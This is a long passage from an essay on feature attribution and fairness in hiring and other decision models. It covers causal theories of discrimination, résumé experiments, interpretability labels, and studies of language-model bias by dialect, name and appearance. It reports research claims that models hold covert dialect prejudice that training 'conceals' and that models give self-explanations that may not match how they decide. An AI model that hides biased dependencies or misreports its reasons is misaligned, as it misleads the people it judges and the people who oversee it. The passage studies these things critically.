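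| How the form records gaps | Experience | Record |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 3 | 3 |
| Two answers | 2.67 | 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.33 |

The attribution for experience fell by a third of a point because someone redesigned a form. The analyst can restore the original figures by treating the two answers as one feature, but she first has to decide that they belong together. That decision is easy for gaps, but it is much harder to say whether an applicant's name, school and neighbourhood are separate features or parts of the applicant's race.

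### The constructivist argument

Many attribution methods and experiments change one feature and hold everything else fixed. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu deny that this isolates the effect of a category such as race or sex. They are constructivists, meaning they think such a category consists partly of the social practices and relations attached to it, not just of a bodily trait or ancestry.

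Their objection is not that nobody can change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann (2018), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, says that the usual debate about this practical limit misses the real problem. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, go on to reject the constructivists' conclusion but first set out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

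1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she receives worse treatment than others and her race causes it.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if an intervention could change race without also being an intervention on the model's other variables. This requirement is called modularity.
3. Race consists partly of social facts, such as those about names, schooling and work, so an intervention on race is also an intervention on them.
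4. Causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

The third step depends on the difference between causing something and being part of it. When a rock hits a window and breaks it, the hit and the break are separate events, one after the other. Hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule, not a cause of it in this sense. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) illustrates the difference with Catholicism. A researcher who tried to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding fixed Sunday Mass, the authority of the Pope and belief in the resurrection would remove much of what it is to be Catholic. If every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, Catholicism would be a different religion, yet a modular diagram implies that its other effects would continue as before.

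Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Analysts usually draw a causal diagram with an arrow from sex to department and arrows from both to admission, and they treat the direct arrow from sex to admission as the discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social category, so an analyst who holds the department fixed removes part of what she wanted to study.

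To argue that sex is a social category and not simply a bodily trait, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't the kind of wrong that worries people about sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect anyone's life elsewhere. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be more like sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that discrimination is a special wrong because of the same social pattern that the diagram separates from sex.

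The earlobe argument shows that the pattern affects how wrong the act is, but not that the pattern is part of sex. Similarly, being at the edge of a cliff makes pushing someone much worse, but the cliff isn't part of the push. A critic could accept the earlobe argument and still treat sex as a trait with a terrible social history.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that an experimenter can tell a decision-maker that a particular candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and record the decision. Their argument concerns what the experimenter can conclude from the result about the category in general. Likewise, a developer can change the entry for sex in a hiring model's input and correctly report how much the score changes, but the argument applies when she calls that change the effect of sex.

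### A résumé with a different name

In the best-known test case, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names typical of either Black or white Americans. Résumés with white names received 50% more calls for interviews. Only the name had changed, so it is natural to conclude that race alone made the difference.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that more than one thing had changed for the reader. They cite studies in which names typical of Black Americans also prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. Such beliefs can affect how an employer reads the lines that stayed the same. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as

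E[ Y(b, x) − Y(w, x) ]

where Y is the decision, b and w are the perceptions that the person is Black or white, x is the rest of the file, and E is the average over many cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace it with

E[ Y(b bx) − Y(w wx) ]

where bx is not a product but the file as someone reads it when she takes it to be a Black person's. They leave out the comma on purpose, because they regard the perception of race and the reading of the file as a single bundle and not as two separate inputs to the decision.

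Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when the alleged offences, the number of earlier arrests and other details of the file were the same, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. But Black Americans face a higher risk of arrest over their lifetimes. A prosecutor who knows this may give a record without arrests more weight in a Black person's file than in a white person's. Equal charging rates are therefore evidence of fair treatment only if prosecutors should ignore the difference in arrest risk, and charging data cannot settle whether they should.

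Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers who run such tests to state openly what they take race to be and which people they think deserve equal treatment. They don't call the tests impossible or misguided, and they don't dispute the moral conclusions that many people have drawn from the résumé experiments. This position is weaker than step 4 of the argument and easier to defend.

### Perceptions and signals

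Greiner and Rubin defend the experiments on the grounds that they change the employer's perception of race, not race itself. Mossé and colleagues reply that the same difficulty arises for perceived race, because a perception of someone's race is tied to perceptions of her schooling and background. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger also objects that earlier discrimination may have kept a candidate from gaining qualifications, and the current employer's perception of her can't have caused that. A model of hiring therefore needs to include race as well as the perception of it.

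Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the résumé experiment differently. The experimenter changes a signal of race to the value it would probably have had if the candidate's race were different, which is why an arbitrary change of name wouldn't work. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked names against birth certificates and a survey, and left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents didn't recognise those names as typically Black.

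Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery in a catalogue and see what buyers offer. Authenticity is valuable only because of social conventions, but it isn't the same thing as the catalogue description. In the same way, race can be a social status without consisting of the names and other cues that reveal it. Weinberger can therefore accept that race is a social construct and still reject step 3, at least for the signals in the experiment.

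Weinberger concedes in reply that claims of discrimination have no clear causal meaning once the list of signals to change is open-ended. For example, academics restaged a 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with a man as Clinton and a woman as Trump, copying the words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps voters had not held Clinton's sex against her. Or perhaps people judge a smile differently in a man, in which case the actor should have smiled less, and every other gesture might need a similar correction.

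Weinberger also grants that the method presupposes a distinction between race and class and can't supply one. It also needs a moral assumption about whether an employer may fairly rely on qualifications that earlier discrimination has affected. But giving up causal claims about race altogether would create a serious problem. A law against racial discrimination has to distinguish rejecting someone because of race from rejecting them out of simple dislike, and Weinberger doesn't see how it could do so without such claims.

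Résumé screening by a language model is close to the narrow setting where this defence works best, because the model receives only text and the experimenter controls all of it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, described earlier, measures the effect of names in that setting by pairing profiles that differ only in name. Its results don't show how the model would treat an applicant whose school or hobbies also signal her race.

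### Race as a summary of finer features

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may consist of social facts and still argue that it can be a cause. They borrow a philosophical example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Testing the effect of red doesn't require changing the colour to blue while keeping the shade crimson. A coarse causal model includes red and blue, a finer one includes the shades, and a mapping connects the two models. Modularity only has to hold within each model. Similarly, race can belong to a coarse model, and names, schools and ancestry to a finer one.

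The mapping must be causally consistent, which means that all the detailed changes that count as the same coarse change have approximately the same effect. Suppose a hiring model's score falls by 2.1 points when an analyst replaces the name Greg with Jamal, and by 1.9 when she replaces Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. "Race lowers the score by about 2" would be a fair summary. If the effects were 3.5 and 0.5, the average would still be 2, but neither effect would be close to it.

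This makes part of the dispute testable, and testing is easy when the decision-maker is a model that anyone with access can run thousands of times. The analyst still has to make judgements. For example, Harvard and Howard also differ in how employers rank them, so the analyst has to decide whether that ranking is part of race or separate from it. Mossé and colleagues leave it open whether race would pass the test across many settings, and they accept that someone has to argue for the moral relevance of each comparison. On their account and on Weinberger's, whether an attribution to a race column is the effect of race depends on what the analyst counts as part of race.

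Deleting a protected attribute, such as gender, from a model's inputs doesn't guarantee that the model treats groups the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second model trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's Shapley values alone. If the inspector does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even if it approves them at the same rate. The inspector can detect a model that favours women on one feature and penalises them on another, so that the effects cancel out.

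However, a model might give everyone 2 points per year of experience. If the men in the data have worked longer on average, the attributions to experience will help the inspector guess who is a man, even though the model applies the same rule to everyone. Ferrara's definition of equal treatment also rules out indirect dependence on the group, so this model might fail it. Whether it should fail depends on whether shorter careers are part of what society attaches to being a woman or a separate fact about qualifications, which is the question the constructivists raised.

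### Using social theory to decide what to examine

Radford and Joseph argue that no technical method can make such decisions, and that researchers who apply machine learning to social data need social theory to make them. By social theory they mean scientifically defined concepts, such as race, class and institution, and research findings on their causes and consequences.

One example is the choice of target variable. A researcher who wants to predict people's politics from their posts could predict whether they are liberal or whether they are Democrats. According to partisan identity theory, people are Democrats because they identify with Democrats, not because they support particular policies. Radford and Joseph therefore advise researchers studying party to look at whose side people take in an argument. The choice of target also affects how to interpret an attribution. A low score for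 words about health care would be puzzling in a model of ideology but unsurprising in a model of party loyalty.

Radford and Joseph's example about data selection is stronger because the harm is measurable. Blodgett and colleagues found that language-identification software that performed well on many kinds of text often failed to recognise African-American English on social media as English. Researchers had used the software to remove foreign-language posts, and so had removed many posts by Black Americans. An attribution computed on the remaining posts can't show that these posts are missing. Radford and Joseph say that linguists' work on dialects could have warned the researchers, because dialects may differ in the letter sequences that the software relies on.

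The warning would have been useful, since a developer can't test for every possible failure. But it took a test of the software to establish the failure, and Radford and Joseph overstate their case when they write that "theory alone" can lead researchers to valid models. They acknowledge that scientific accounts of race compete, and a developer still has to choose between them. One who follows Hu and Kohler-Hausmann will hesitate to hold the applicant's university fixed, while one who follows Weinberger may do so if she thinks employers are entitled to consider it.

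### Important to whom

Even with the columns settled, "importance" can mean several things. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic Values in Feature Importance Methods*, approach this through feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know. They object that developers of attribution methods call certain properties desirable without saying for whom or for what purpose, as if the developers had a "view from nowhere" that didn't depend on anyone's position. They prefer Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledge, which is that people always know things from some position, but some accounts are still less false than others.

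Part of their evidence is historical. Statisticians had often used importance to pick the few variables worth keeping in a model meant to describe reality. Leo Breiman instead suggested counting a variable as important if deleting it seriously harms predictive accuracy. His definition suits someone who wants good predictions, but Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that it became dominant partly through historical accident. They also point out that game theorists themselves have called some of the conditions behind Shapley's rule "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". The redesigned form gives some support to that suspicion, because treating the columns symmetrically gave more credit to the fact that took up two of them.

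User studies also suggest that an explanation method's success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. One study they cite found that SHAP was of little help to data scientists looking for obvious problems in their data, while another found that its explanations matched human intuition well.

Hancox-Li and Kumar acknowledge that developers have a good reason to rely on mathematical conditions. When an explanation looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the method or the model is at fault, and a proof at least guarantees something about the method. This justifies proving theorems, but not using one set of conditions for every purpose. The critique also does not imply that the arithmetic is a matter of perspective once the model, the columns, the reference and the method are fixed.

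Hancox-Li and Kumar also report a bolder claim from feminist epistemology, that the people with the least power may be able to give a more accurate account. The hiring example supports a modest version of this claim. Applicants who have been out of work may know that their certificates lapsed during that time, even if the developers have never thought of it, so the developers should ask them. Somebody still has to record the certificates and check whether the applicants are right.

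### Naming the features inside a network

Researchers also attribute outputs to features inside a neural network, as *Matryoshka attribution* does. These features come from the network's own activity instead of a list of columns that someone drew up. The activity is a long list of numbers, and researchers commonly use a second network to break it down into components that are each active on only a few inputs. The components come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which each one is most active and writes a label for it.

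In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this approach on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The attribution led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer. The researchers had grouped and named these features by hand, so they checked the names by replacing the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

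This check resembles the test of causal consistency. The label "Texas" implies a particular result when California replaces it, and the intervention on the network produced that result. The two are similar because Mossé and colleagues draw on the theory of causal abstraction, which researchers have also proposed as a foundation for explaining how neural networks work internally.

Texas is an easy case because everyone agrees which city is its capital. Suppose a résumé-screening model has an internal feature that responds to women's first names, women's colleges, maternity leave and nursing. A researcher might label the feature "woman", "care work" or "time out of employment", and the texts that activate it most would fit all three labels. To repeat the California test, she would have to replace this feature with one for men. She could take the replacement's activity from copies of the same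 résumés with only the first name changed, or from résumés of typical male applicants, which may also mention engineering or military service. The constructivists and their critics would disagree about which replacement tests the effect of sex. There is also no agreed answer, like "Sacramento", for how this applicant would have fared as a man.

She can still test narrower claims. If the feature stays inactive when only the first name changes from a man's to a woman's, "woman" is a misleading label. If suppressing the feature changes decisions about male nurses, the feature affects more than the treatment of women. A label written by another language model needs the same tests, and a check that the label predicts when the feature is active on new texts. A label that passes that check may still be too coarse, because the labelling model probably learned from much the same writing as the model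 it describes and may associate women with nursing for the same reasons.

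## What it means to ask why a feature is salient

A feature is salient when it stands out as a signal. This can mean that a model's output changes with the feature, that the feature helps predict the target in a dataset, or that people draw conclusions from it. An applicant who asks why her career gap matters could mean any of these, and she could also mean that it shouldn't matter.

### Four questions about a career gap

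Recruiters at the firm discussed earlier turned away people with lapsed certificates and never cared about gaps. The firm's records include gaps in employment and in pension contributions but not certificates, and the model trained on them deducts 4 points for an employment gap.

She might be asking why the model learned this dependence in training. The records had no column for certificates, so training could reduce the model's errors only by using something that tends to accompany a lapse, and chance may have decided which of the two gaps it used. Developers can test these explanations by retraining the model with different random numbers or with certificates added to the records. If the deduction disappears when certificates are added, their absence explains it.

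A different question is why the gap predicts invitations in the records. It does so because certificates lapse while people are out of work. An analyst could establish this without the model by looking up past applicants' certificates and checking whether the gap still predicts invitations among people whose certificates were valid.

Someone may also want to know why people treat a gap as a signal. Recruiters at this firm don't, so the question assumes something false in their case. Recruiters elsewhere may take a gap as a sign of weak commitment or outdated skills. Finding out which requires evidence about recruiters, such as interviews or experiments in which they see the same gap with different explanations. If they stop minding the gap when the applicant spent it on a training course, they were probably worried about skills.

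Finally, she may be asking why using the gap is a matter of fairness or respect. Suppose many of the applicants with gaps had been caring for relatives, and some had kept their certificates valid. The model deducts 4 points from them for something the recruiters never held against anyone. Whether this is wrong depends partly on facts about who has gaps, why, and how well they do the job. It also depends on a moral premise, such as that an employer shouldn't penalise people for caring for relatives if they can do the work. A survey can measure how many people accept this premise, but it can't show whether they are right to accept it.

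The answers can change separately. If the firm starts renewing everybody's certificates, gaps will stop predicting invitations, but the model will keep deducting 4 points until someone retrains it. At another firm, the answers might form a single chain in which recruiters distrust gaps, so people with gaps get fewer invitations, so a model trained on the records deducts points for gaps. The experiments below measure the last link of such a chain, the model's dependence on a feature. The researchers' explanations concern the earlier links.

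### Why a low price lowers the score

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how a language model weighs the attributes of freelancers. All five researchers work at Malt, a European freelance marketplace that uses the model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They created 16 descriptions of software projects and 10,800 freelancer profiles, varying skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education, name and other attributes independently. The model rated each of the 172,800 project-profile pairs three times, giving the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 and a justification of at most two sentences.

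A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, so the weights describe the model's behaviour on these profiles well. In a version presented at a workshop in September 2025, Hoffmann and colleagues list the largest effect of each attribute, measured against a well-matched candidate with a European man's name and a master's degree.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Largest effect on the score |
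|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.69 |
| Daily rate above or below the offer | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.50 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

Every project offered €400 a day, and the freelancers asked for between €300 and €500. Asking for more than €400 lowered the score, as expected, but surprisingly, so did asking for less. Because the attributes varied independently, short experience or a weak reputation elsewhere in the profile can't explain the penalty for a low rate.

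Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the model takes a low rate as a sign of inexperience or low confidence. They cite the economic theory of signalling, in which buyers who can't observe quality infer it from other things, such as the price. They also quote a justification in which the model wrote that the rate "may indicate limited experience". They acknowledge that a freelancer may ask for less for strategic reasons or because she urgently needs money, in which case passing her over could be a mistake.

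A simpler explanation is that the score falls as the freelancer's rate gets further from the project's, regardless of what a low rate suggests about quality. The experiment can't rule this out because every project offered €400. If a freelancer asking for €300 received no penalty when the project also offered €300, the mismatch would be the better explanation. Adding a reason for the low rate to her profile, such as a discount for first-time clients, would test whether the penalty has anything to do with confidence.

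Neither test would show why training produced the penalty, or whether clients judge low prices the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues propose showing the profiles to human recruiters, who would have a reason to answer honestly because their ratings would determine which freelancers Malt recommends to them. This would show whether recruiters mark down low rates, but not why.

The near-zero averages for names also hide some differences. A low rate lowered women's scores more than men's, and a high rate lowered them less. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the model may treat women as less confident or easier to bargain with, which again goes beyond what they measured. A lack of experience lowered scores by 0.07 points less for men with Arabic names than for men with European names, while a lack of reputation lowered them by 0.07 points more. The researchers conclude that weak signals, including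 a partial skill match, hurt minority candidates more, but their estimates show slightly smaller skill penalties for Arabic names. All these differences are small compared with the scores' standard deviation of 1.3 points.

The weights also depend on the task. Names and education had more influence when the model ranked three profiles together than when it scored them one at a time. Among writers of web content, women's names lowered the average score, so an explanation of how the model treats programmers might not apply to writers.

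### Clothes, beards and glasses

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They generated 500 artificial faces and edited one visible attribute at a time, for example by adding glasses. They then showed six open models 15,726 images covering 34 kinds of edit, and had them choose between 25 pairs of descriptions, such as "honest" or "fraudulent" and "wealthy" or "poor". They measured how much each edit changed the share of favourable choices.

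On average, new clothing raised that share by about 4.6 percentage points, facial hair by 4.2, makeup by 3.7 and eyewear by 3.5. Worn or distressed clothing lowered it, with a typical shift of 16.7 points, compared with 12.1 for business clothes. Fifteen of the edits accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift.

These 15 edits are almost half of the 34, though Kolli and colleagues describe them as a small set of cues. If all the edits had mattered equally, it would have taken 27 to account for the same share. The count also depends on how the researchers drew up the list. At least nine of the 34 edits are styles of clothing, and the researchers left out edits that were hard to see. As with the redesigned application form, splitting or merging entries would change the count.

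Kolli and colleagues point out that the figure for clothing also includes any effect of a wider view, because the original pictures show only the head and shoulders, while the pictures with new clothes show the whole body. Comparing one outfit with another avoids this problem. On young faces, smart casual clothes raised the share of favourable choices by 8.2 points and streetwear lowered it by 6.7. Clothing therefore affects the models' choices, even if its average effect is uncertain.

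Kolli and colleagues write that the strongest effects mostly come from cues of deliberate self-presentation rather than biological features that nobody chose. They base this reading on psychological research into how people judge faces. Their experiment had no human judges, so it can't show why people treat clothes as a signal.

The reading also only partly fits the models' choices. People choose piercings and hats too, but these had average effects near zero. Acne, which nobody chooses, lowered the share by 6.5 points on young faces, almost as much as streetwear. The size of the edit might explain some of the pattern, since a beard changes much more of the picture than a nose ring. Researchers could test whether choice matters by keeping the picture the same and adding a caption saying that the person's employer requires the outfit. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the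 effects of visual cues and not the mechanisms behind them.

They make a similar inference about multiple piercings, which lowered the share by 2.3 points for men and raised it by 1.1 points for women. They conclude that the same cue has opposite social meanings depending on gender, but they measured only opposite shifts in the models' choices. Learning what piercings mean would require studying the people who wear them and the people who see them.

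The size of a shift doesn't measure how unfair it is either. The choice between "stylish" and "unstylish" shifted by far the most, at 24.4 points, while "honest" and "loyal" barely moved. Clothes are relevant evidence of style, so that shift may be harmless, but a one-point shift in "honest" could be serious if a landlord or a court relied on it. The averages also depend on which descriptions the researchers counted as favourable, such as "extraverted" over "introverted" and "home owner" over "renter". Finally, the prompt told the models to judge only by visible appearance, and they may use a photograph attached to a full application differently.

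### Single features of a dialect

Researchers have tested rival explanations more thoroughly for dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge a speaker after hearing recordings in different dialects. They tested 12 versions of models, now old, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models read tweets in African American English or standard American English and described the writers. The prompts did not mention race.

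For GPT-2 and two other early models, the adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Participants in a 1933 study of American stereotypes had chosen the same words for African Americans. When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, including "brilliant" and "passionate".

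In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of the study, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge defendants from unrelated statements. It chose conviction for 49.8% of the statements in African American English and 35.3% of those in standard English. They also tested eight features of the dialect separately, using pairs such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". They measured how much more strongly three early models associated the 1933 stereotypes with the dialect version, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

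All eight features strengthened the association on average. The habitual "be" had the largest effect (0.111), followed by "finna", meaning "about to" (0.070). Leaving the "s" off a verb, as in "she sing", had the smallest (0.013). The order varied between models. "Finna" had the largest effect in RoBERTa (0.230), but its effect in T5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models respond this way to any dialect, using stories that other researchers had translated into several dialects. Appalachian English evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as African American English (0.015 against 0.029), and Indian English had no detectable effect on average. "Finna" also had about twice the effect of "fixin to", its equivalent in Southern dialects. To test whether any departure from standard English is enough, the researchers altered about a quarter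 of the words at random. The garbled text evoked the stereotypes less than African American English did, even though it was much harder for the models to predict.

These controls make it likely that the models respond to something specific to African American English. The averages make the comparison between dialects look more conclusive than it is, because in RoBERTa, Indian English had nearly the same effect as African American English (0.046 and 0.053). The researchers also measured only stereotypes about African Americans, so they could have missed a prejudice against Indian English that involved other adjectives.

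Because people hold these stereotypes, Hofmann and colleagues infer that the models learned them from their training text. This is plausible, and the resemblance to the 1933 list supports it, but none of these tests varied the training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research showing that filters meant to remove low-quality or toxic text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which accounts for only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training, also often score African American English lower than other text. Scarcity might explain why models understand the dialect badly, but not why they associate it with laziness, especially as the garbled text evoked the stereotypes less. To find the source, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without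 the suspected texts.

Hofmann and colleagues also say that training on human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. They found that models gave favourable answers to direct questions about African Americans but had unfavourable associations with the dialect. "Conceal" suggests that the model hides an attitude, but the same results would follow if the training had changed only the answers to questions that mention race.

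Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, in which three more recent models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The gap between the dialects grew when a model saw both tweets together, much as names counted for more when Gemini ranked freelancers. It also grew when the prompt named the dialect, which they present as contradicting the earlier work. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a tweet, so a model could give favourable answers about the group and still rate the labelled tweets lower.

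Kondapally and colleagues also retrained one model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The retraining narrowed the gap for some traits, though less consistently when the model compared the tweets directly. Further training can therefore weaken the dependence, but this doesn't explain how the dependence arose.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate the effect of race from that of a dialect's prestige. They put 260 sentences into standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in Nigerian institutions. Ten open models then judged the speakers as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates. All ten associated African American English and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than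 standard American English for tenants, but worse as the relationship became closer.

Abdullah and Orji attribute the difference in how the models judge the two Nigerian varieties to prestige, since both varieties are associated with the same nationality and race. But the varieties also differ in grammar, vocabulary and distance from American English. In addition, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. The study measured the difference in judgements but took prestige as an explanation from research on people. A variety with low prestige but a written form close to standard English would be a better test.

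A study described by Abdullah and Orji provides direct evidence that people use dialect as a signal. One man phoned the same landlords in three dialects, and in mostly white areas he got far fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English. The study shows how the landlords behaved, but it is not evidence of how any model came to behave similarly.

We can answer the question of fairness without answering the others. The habitual "be" follows a grammatical rule and means that something happens regularly. It isn't evidence that the speaker committed a crime, so it shouldn't affect a verdict, even if nobody ever traces how the association got into the model.

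### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also generate explanations of its own outputs on request, as Gemini did for its scores. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared such explanations with SHAP values. They gave three small open models from 2024 a set of 21 features for each LendingClub loan and asked for the probability of repayment. They also trained LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, on LendingClub records. They then computed SHAP values for 250 loans and asked each language model whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

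AlMarri and colleagues report the comparison for two features, the borrower's ratio of debt to income and the loan's sub-grade, a fine-grained credit rating. The explanations and the SHAP values agreed on the sub-grade. The explanations from all three models described the debt ratio as having a negative effect, but the SHAP values for one model, Gemma-2-9B, suggested that a high ratio raised its estimate of repayment. They conclude that a plausible explanation doesn't always reflect how the model decides.

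One conflict in six comparisons is weak evidence for this. The models answered a general question about each feature, not one about a particular loan. The SHAP values were rough approximations based on only four random orders of the features, so they could also be wrong. The researchers could settle the matter by raising the debt ratio in some loan applications and running Gemma again.

Their results on interest rates are more useful for separating the questions about salience. A higher rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. LightGBM learned from the LendingClub records, while the language models received no example loans and relied on what they had learned earlier. A pattern in these records could explain why the interest rate predicts repayment on LendingClub, but it would not explain well why the language models depend on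 the rate.

Suppose the hiring system is a language model and writes that it rejected the applicant because her gap suggests weak commitment. The company can add a line to her application saying that she spent the time caring for her father and studying for a professional exam, then run the model again. If the score doesn't change, the explanation is probably false, although the gap may still have lowered her score. If the score rises, that gives the explanation some support, but only as an account of how the decision depends on her application. The model can't inspect its own training, so it has no special authority on why training produced that dependence.

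Whether the explanation is faithful hardly matters for the question about people. The model was trained on what people write, so "a gap suggests weak commitment" may be a fair summary of what many recruiters think, but the company would have to ask recruiters to find out. If the model's output also includes an argument that it is unfair to penalise people for caring for a parent, the applicant can judge that argument by its premises, but it isn't evidence that the model ignored her gap.

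## Explaining a feature by social structure

The rejected applicant knows from the company's attribution that her career gap lowered her score by 4 points. Suppose she spent the gap caring for her father, because the family couldn't afford a carer and her brother earned more than she did. These facts help explain the gap, but none of them appears in her application.

A structural explanation accounts for an outcome by the position people occupy in a system of rules, resources and norms. *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation* (2019) contrasts this with individualistic explanation, which cites only the person or thing in question and its properties. A feature attribution for an application is individualistic, because it assigns every number to an entry about the applicant.

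### Why Mary got the only A

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave the standard example in 1981, and *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) discusses it at length. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final and gets the A. She got it because her final was the best and the teacher allowed only one A. The originality and thoughtfulness of her work are not enough to explain the grade, since other students may have written finals like that too.

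Garfinkel held that explanations answer questions, and that a question usually implies a contrast. "Why did Mary get an A?" may mean why she got an A rather than a B, or why she, rather than Bob, got the A. Haslanger adds the question of why Mary, rather than Barack Obama, got an A. The answer is that Mary was registered for the class.

The curve also limits which results are possible. If each of the 50 students could receive any of three grades independently, there would be 3⁵⁰ possible results, or about 7 × 10²³. The curve leaves only 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!), or about 3 × 10¹⁵, roughly one in 230 million. In all of these, Bob can have the A only if Mary doesn't. Garfinkel calls such limits structural conditions. Haslanger points out that they are facts about the class and not just about the conversation, so an answer that ignores the curve is inadequate even if the person asking has never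 heard of it.

The reference in an attribution partly answers the question "rather than what?" An analyst who compares Mary's final with Bob's is asking why Mary got the A and Bob didn't, while one who compares it with typical B papers is asking why Mary didn't get a B. But a reference only provides other feature values for comparison. The rule that turns the features into a grade stays the same, so no choice of reference can reveal the curve.

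Including other people's work among the features helps a little. Take a class of two in which only the better student gets an A. Last term Mary scored 80 and Bob 84, and this term she scored 83 and he scored 82. Neither change alone would have earned Mary the A, since her 83 is below his earlier 84 and her earlier 80 is below his 82. With last term as the reference, Shapley's rule therefore gives half the credit for her A to Bob's decline. The limit of one A still gets no credit. To give it any, the analyst would have to make the number of As a feature and choose a reference in which that number was different.

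Hiring often works like Mary's class. If the company interviews only the ten highest-scoring applicants, a score of 2 may be enough to get an interview when few people apply but far too low when many do. The attribution of that score against a fixed reference is the same in both cases.

### Positions in a social structure

*Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) takes its definition of social structure from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In her account, a social structure combines institutional rules, routines of interaction, the use of resources, and physical things such as buildings and roads. People inherit these conditions, which change slowly. The conditions give people options through channels that "both enable action and constrain it".

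In *What is social structural explanation?*, Ross (2023) retells a case of Haslanger's that shows how ordinary such a constraint can be. Jason takes the first bus, a 45-minute ride, to a factory shift that starts at six in the morning. The city cancels the early service to save money, his manager has no other shift to offer, and he can't afford another way to travel. Jason loses his job even though he wanted to keep it and did nothing differently.

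Haslanger applies the idea to the question of why women remain economically disadvantaged relative to men. She distinguishes three kinds of explanation. A biologistic explanation is that women are innately less well equipped for highly paid jobs. An individualistic one is that more women than men prefer time with their children to a high-paying career. A structural one is that women occupy positions in an economic system that repeatedly puts them at a disadvantage.

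She borrows an example from Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd to show how the structural explanation could work. Larry and Lisa are equally talented, educated and experienced, and neither has any prejudice about who should look after children. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare. Where they live, women earn on average 75% of what men earn. If Larry could earn 100 and Lisa 75, the household keeps 100 when she stops working and 75 when he does, so it is reasonable for her to stop. Larry then gains experience and, with it, more power in the relationship. Employers, seeing that women leave more often, become reluctant to rely on them, so the jobs open to most women pay less. This maintains the pay gap that made the couple's decision reasonable.

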